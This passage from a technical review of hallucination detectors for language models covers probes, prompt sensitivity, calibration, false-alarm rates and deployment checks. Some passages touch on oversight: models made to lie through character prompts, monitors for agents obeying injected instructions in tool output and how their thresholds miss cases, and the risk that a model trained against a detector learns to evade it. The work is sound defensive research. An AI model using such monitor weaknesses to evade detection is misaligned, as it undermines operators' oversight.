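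The researchers describe the change as role-play rather than a permanent change in what the model knows. In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, the margin switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Science-fiction stories caused much smaller changes, perhaps because they were clearly fictional. When the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims, the chakras margin moved back toward the correct side but did not become positive.

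The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. It also occurred when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma instead of replaying a script. The main evidence still comes from a few unusual conversations. Whether a model has conscious experience is also more disputed than the science questions, but the chakras result does not depend on how that question is labelled.

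### Role-play and earlier sentences

Short contexts can also affect a probe. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed supporting, contradicting and negated sentences before a statement. The probes' scores usually responded to the context, but they often changed even when the earlier sentences were irrelevant to whether the statement was true. The researchers also moved the hidden state of an earlier sentence along the probe's direction, which influenced the score of the later statement. The direction therefore seems to play some part in how the model uses context.

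Some sensitivity to context is desirable, because a detector of unsupported text has to take a supplied document into account. The document may contain errors, though, and a detector of false claims should not accept them as true.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Their dataset contains 8,916 answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-4-31B. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said as an ordinary assistant. These are false answers that a prompt deliberately elicits, so the test covers a narrower problem than hallucination in general.

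At first, every false answer came with a character prompt and every true answer with an ordinary one. A probe could get a perfect score by recognising the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers after the same character prompt, and many of the probes failed. To find out why, they built three more datasets in which truth conflicted with something that usually accompanies it:

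- For likelihood, earlier examples and a scoring rule rewarded wrong answers, making a wrong answer more probable than the right one.
- For a character's belief, the prompt said that a person named Nora believed 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to express that belief.
- For compliance, the prompt required an answer in square brackets. The wrong answer "[11]" to 7 + 6 followed the instruction, while the right answer "(13)" did not.

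Every existing probe failed at least one of these tests. This suggests that some had learned to detect answers that are probable or that follow instructions, and such answers are usually true in the probes' training data.

### Training on more varied prompts

The most direct remedy is to train the probe on the kinds of input that mislead it. This can work completely when the training data includes the new condition, as in Jayabahu's game when the probe trained on rivals as well as allies. It may not help with conditions that the training data leaves out. Lampinen and colleagues included opposite-day examples to make the probe consistent under that prompt, but the topic-related margins still reversed in the longer conversations, about as much as with a probe trained without them.

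Von Klinski and colleagues trained a linear probe on elementary facts and on cases where the instructions conflicted with the true answer. This probe had the best overall results on the character and conflict tests, and was the only one to pass all three conflict tests. Because the training examples separate truth from obedience, the probe cannot rely on obedience alone. But the same researchers designed the probe and the tests, so prompts written by other researchers would better measure how widely the improvement applies.

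Training on more varied answers can also help, though the measured gain is smaller. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that training on four kinds of corrupted answer raised AUROC by about 0.03 to 0.04 over training on the best single kind. They varied the errors in the answers, not the wording of the prompts, so their result doesn't show how much paraphrased questions would add.

Haller and colleagues trained probes entirely on altered text, and the probes still did worse as the text became less familiar. Adding some typos to an ordinary training set is therefore unlikely to do better at the same layer with the same amount of data. Using a different layer, training on more examples or correcting the typos before the model reads them might recover more of the lost performance, but their experiment did not test these options.

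Another option is to change the language model. *Hallucination-R1* describes fine-tuning a question-answering model on difficult paraphrases paired with the original reference answers, to make its answers more consistent when questions are reworded. But fine-tuning also changes the activations, so researchers would have to check whether an existing probe still works or train a new one.

Sensitivity to wording can itself be evidence of an error. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes a detector that removes or replaces individual keywords in the prompt and measures how the model's preference between answers changes. It records which keywords shift that preference and in which direction, so it can show whether an answer depends on a relevant condition or on a misleading association. The detector has to run the model again for each change, so it is slower than a probe.

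## Error rates and costs in use

A detector whose AUROC stays high on new wording can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. Anyone acting on its flags needs to know what fraction of them are correct. That fraction depends heavily on how often the model hallucinates, which AUROC does not account for.

### From AUROC to false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 90% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If a fraction π of all answers are hallucinated, the share of flags that are right, or precision, is

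$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi)}$$

For 1,000 answers, this gives:

| Hallucinated answers | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right | Unflagged answers that are hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 315 | 65 | 83% | 5.6% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% | 0.1% |

The first row is close to the RAGTruth test set, where 34.9% of responses contain hallucinations. The same detector, with the same AUROC, would produce mostly false alarms on a model that hallucinates in 5% of its answers.

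The example also uses optimistic error rates. If the scores in both classes have bell-shaped distributions of equal width, a detector needs an AUROC of about 0.965 to catch 90% of hallucinations at a 10% false-alarm rate. With an AUROC of 0.90, it catches only about 70%. On long answers, the best detectors tested by Obeso and colleagues had AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.90 and caught 68% and 72% of invented entities at the same false-alarm rate. They consider this too unreliable for production.

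Those rates apply to single entities, and a long answer contains many. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, counted about 63 checkable entities per answer on similar prompts. At a 10% false-alarm rate, an answer with 60 correct entities would get six false flags on average. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* independent checks as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the false-alarm rate per check. A 5% rate therefore grows to about 40% over ten checks. Because one false flag can interrupt a harmless session, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets its thresholds at the level of whole sessions.

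### Calibration and thresholds

A detector is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, about 70% of the answers it scores at 0.7 should turn out to be hallucinated. Calibration on one workload does not carry over to another with a different hallucination rate. If the rate changes from π to π′ and nothing else does, Bayes' rule gives the corrected odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

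A score of 0.5 from a detector calibrated at a 35% hallucination rate corresponds to a 9% probability of hallucination when the rate is 5%. An operator who keeps flagging everything above 0.5 would therefore flag many answers that are very likely sound.

Rathmayr and colleagues saw this kind of failure with their observer probes. On the full RAGTruth test set, the default threshold of 0.5 gave an F1 within 0.006 of the best achievable at any threshold. On responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which hallucinated in roughly 10% of cases, F1 fell from 0.76 to about 0.40. The lower hallucination rate explains part of the drop. For the detector in the example above, lowering the rate from 35% to 10% would reduce F1 from 0.86 to 0.64. The probes also ranked these two generators' errors less accurately, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82.

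A detector's scores can shift even when the hallucination rate stays the same. Gao tested activation monitors that predict whether an AI agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate gave rates of 18.7% and 20.0% in testing. Another monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the threshold set for 5% false alarms. These monitors don't detect hallucinations, but thresholds for hallucination detectors are set in the same way.

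Setting a strict threshold also requires a minimum amount of data. Suppose an operator collects *m* independent sound answers and flags only new answers that score higher than all of them. The chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds *α* is then at most (1 − *α*)ᵐ. The operator needs 59 sound answers to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to be equally confident that it is below 1%. This calculation does not show how many hallucinations the threshold would catch, which could be very few.

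The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) models a system that drafts customer-service replies, assuming that an error reaching a customer costs $50 and a senior agent's review of a correct draft costs $0.42. Reviewing a draft then saves money if its chance of being wrong is above about 0.8%. At a 1% hallucination rate, 92% of the example detector's flags are false alarms, but it would still cut the cost per 1,000 replies from $500 to about $92 if reviewers fix every error in the flagged drafts. If a false alarm cost as much as a missed error, however, using the detector would be ten times as expensive as having none.

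### Comparison with other detectors

Methods differ most clearly in the access and computation they need:

| Method | Access needed | Extra computation per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Output probability | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Probe on the generator | Activations | Almost none |
| Probe on an observer | Text | One forward pass of the observer |
| Text classifier | Text, usually with a source document | One pass of a smaller model |
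| Prompted judge | Text | A call to a language model, plus any searches |
| Repeated sampling | Text, and the ability to query the model again | Often five to ten more answers |

Both kinds of probe also need labeled training data, as do most text classifiers. Some services return probabilities for only a few candidate tokens, but that can be enough to train a detector. *HALT* (2026) uses the top 20 token probabilities at each step and treats them as a time series.

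Rathmayr and colleagues compared several methods on the same 2,700 RAGTruth responses:

| Detector | AUROC | F1 at threshold 0.5 | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge (Qwen2.5-3B) | 0.661 | 0.239 | 41 ms |
| LettuceDetect (text classifier) | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-3B | 0.879 | 0.738 | 60 ms |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 ms |
| LettuceDetect and 14B probe, averaged | 0.924 | 0.820 | at least 198 ms |

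The probes ranked responses better than the text classifier, but the classifier made better decisions at the default threshold. The judge's low F1 seems to come from its almost never answering "Yes" to the researchers' single untuned prompt. (The judge's time comes from a different machine. The combined time assumes that both detectors run in parallel without slowing each other, and a separate test found that they took about a third longer.)

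Studies disagree on whether probes beat plain output probabilities. Output confidence did better than probes in five of the seven models that Roy and colleagues tested on trivia. Obeso and colleagues found that the answer depends on the task and the model. In this table, "token uncertainty" is the better of two measures based on output probabilities, and the probe is an ordinary linear one:

| Task and model | Token uncertainty | Semantic entropy | Linear probe |
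|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 |
| Trivia, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 |
| Long factual answers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.760 | 0.719 | 0.854 |
| Long factual answers, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 |
| Long medical answers, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 |

Answer length probably explains much of the pattern, because a low probability is more likely to reflect the choice of wording when the answer is long than when it is a single word. The amount of labeled data matters too. Roy and colleagues had 500 questions per model, while Obeso and colleagues trained on about 25,000 labeled answers. Output probabilities are therefore the better starting point for an operator with short answers and few labels, while an operator with long answers and thousands of labels has good reason to try a probe.

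Repeated sampling is usually the slowest of these methods. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that SAPLMA added 111 milliseconds per prompt, whereas SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between samples, needed ten more runs of the model. On a 70-billion-parameter model, EigenScore took about six hours per dataset. *OpenHalDet*, which compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, finds that gathering the evidence often takes longer than scoring it. It also finds that access to a model's internals raises the best achievable performance but does not reliably improve results.

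Sampling can still be more accurate. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026), methods based on agreement between samples had higher precision and accuracy than a detector using internal states, which had higher recall. This may only be because the internal-state detector had a lower threshold. A fair comparison would set both methods to the same false-alarm rate.

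The best method may also differ between similar models. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested four detectors, none of them a probe, on 4-bit versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. The ranking almost reversed between the two models, with semantic entropy last on Llama (AUROC 0.691) and first on Qwen (0.892). With only four detectors, chance alone would produce a reversal this strong about one time in six. Each AUROC depends on only 5 to 12 correct answers, because the models apparently got 6.0% and 2.5% of the trivia questions right. Those accuracies are suspiciously low. GPT-2 Small, a much older model with 117 million parameters, got 13.2% on Roy and colleagues' trivia questions, so something may have gone wrong with the prompts or the grading.

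### Which uses tolerate the errors

Ranking answers for human review is the safest use of a detector, because it requires only that the answers be ordered well, with no fixed threshold. At a 5% hallucination rate, reviewers who check the 140 answers that the example detector flags would find 45 hallucinations, compared with about seven in a random sample of 140. The reviewers make the final decision, so a false alarm only wastes their time.

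Flags raised before generation can also be useful, even if they are often wrong. Roy and colleagues' probe on Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.630 before the model wrote its first word. Aَ score that low is too weak to justify refusing a question, but the probe might help a system decide when to search for documents or pass the question to a larger model. A false alarm would then lead to an unnecessary search or an unnecessary use of the larger model.

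Combining a probe with a text checker helps when the two make different mistakes, but how they are combined matters. Rathmayr and colleagues got good results by averaging the scores. They also tried replacing the text classifier's score with the probe's whenever the classifier was uncertain. This raised AUROC by 0.019 to 0.029 over the classifier alone but lowered F1 by 0.026 to 0.042, even at the best threshold, because no single threshold suited the mixture of scores.

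A cascade with two thresholds avoids that problem. The probe classifies the clear cases, and a language model classifies the rest. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that this can match a language-model monitor at a half to a third of the cost, though the task was detecting high-stakes conversations, not hallucinations.

These detectors are poorly suited to certifying that an answer is true. At a 35% hallucination rate, about one in 18 of the answers that pass the example detector would still be hallucinated. At a 1% rate, nearly all the answers that pass would be free of hallucinations, but mostly because 99% of all answers already were. The errors that pass are also likely to include the most convincing ones, such as false answers about familiar subjects that the model recalls in the same way as true ones.

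Blocking answers without human review is risky for the opposite reason. At a 1% hallucination rate, 92% of the answers that the example detector blocked would be sound. Obeso and colleagues made Llama-3.3-70B stop and say "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed a threshold. The model became more accurate on the questions it still answered, but meaningfully reducing hallucinations meant losing about half of the correct answers.

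### Products and training

The clearest public account of activation probes in a product, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), concerns misuse. It describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the researchers say their findings informed the probes Google now runs in its Gemini models. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, so the researchers designed new versions that respond to the highest-scoring part of a text instead of averaging over all of it. A cascade, which used a probe first and consulted a language model in fewer than 10% of cases, had a lower error than the language model alone at about 1/50 of the cost. The paper shows that activation probes can run at scale, but it does not report error rates for hallucination.

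Hallucination detectors offered for production can work from text alone. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* presents HaluGate, which marks unsupported words when a model contradicts data a tool returned. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) lists a token-level F1 of 0.590 for HaluGate and notes that hidden-state probes also score lower at locating each wrong token than at judging a whole response.

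In laboratory tests so far, detectors have also served as a training signal. Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes to train Gemma-3-12B. One probe found checkable entities in an answer and another estimated whether each was hallucinated. When the second probe flagged an entity, the model chose whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and further probes scored its retractions and corrections. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 using a commercial model with web search.

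Hallucinations fell by 58%, but only 10 of those points came from the trained model hallucinating less without corrections. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing contributed the other 48, with 13 from the corrections themselves and 35 from the model hallucinating less in the rest of the answer. Most of the benefit therefore requires running the detector after training. The same commercial model labeled the training data and graded the results, so its mistakes could affect both.

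The flagging probe had an AUROC of 0.94 in validation. In the full system, which used a threshold of 0.7, 85% of the probe's flags were correct, but it caught only 56% of hallucinations. A high threshold can produce low recall even when the ranking is good, so these figures don't necessarily mean the probe got worse.

Training a model against a detector could teach it to evade the detector instead of making fewer errors. To reduce this risk, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The trained model made almost as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not simply learned to say less. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also uses a frozen detector, based on attention heads, and subtracts the detector's estimate of hallucination risk from the reward for a correct answer.

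### Checks before deployment

An operator can find most of these problems with five checks before acting on any flags:

1. Compare the detector with naive baselines, including output probability, answer length and a rule that uses only the type of task. Do this within each task as well as overall.
2. Test it on a dataset from a different source, and check the labels. Mittal and Mittal found that a standard way of grading TruthfulQA answers by word overlap marked about 60% as correct, when published accuracies for models of that size are below 30%. With those labels, all four detectors scored close to chance.
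3. Reword the inputs and grade the new answers again. The test should include the prompt formats, document lengths and long conversations that the product will handle.
4. Repeat the tests after every model update, and refit the probe, layer and threshold if performance has dropped. Prasad and colleagues' reward probes worked about equally well on the original model and the trained one, so an update doesn't always break a detector, but only a test can show this.
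5. Measure error rates on a random sample of real answers, including unflagged ones. Checking only the flagged answers gives the precision but not the number of missed hallucinations. When hallucinations are rare, this takes a lot of labeling. At a 1% rate, 5,000 answers contain only about 50 hallucinations, enough to estimate a 90% catch rate to within about 8 percentage points.
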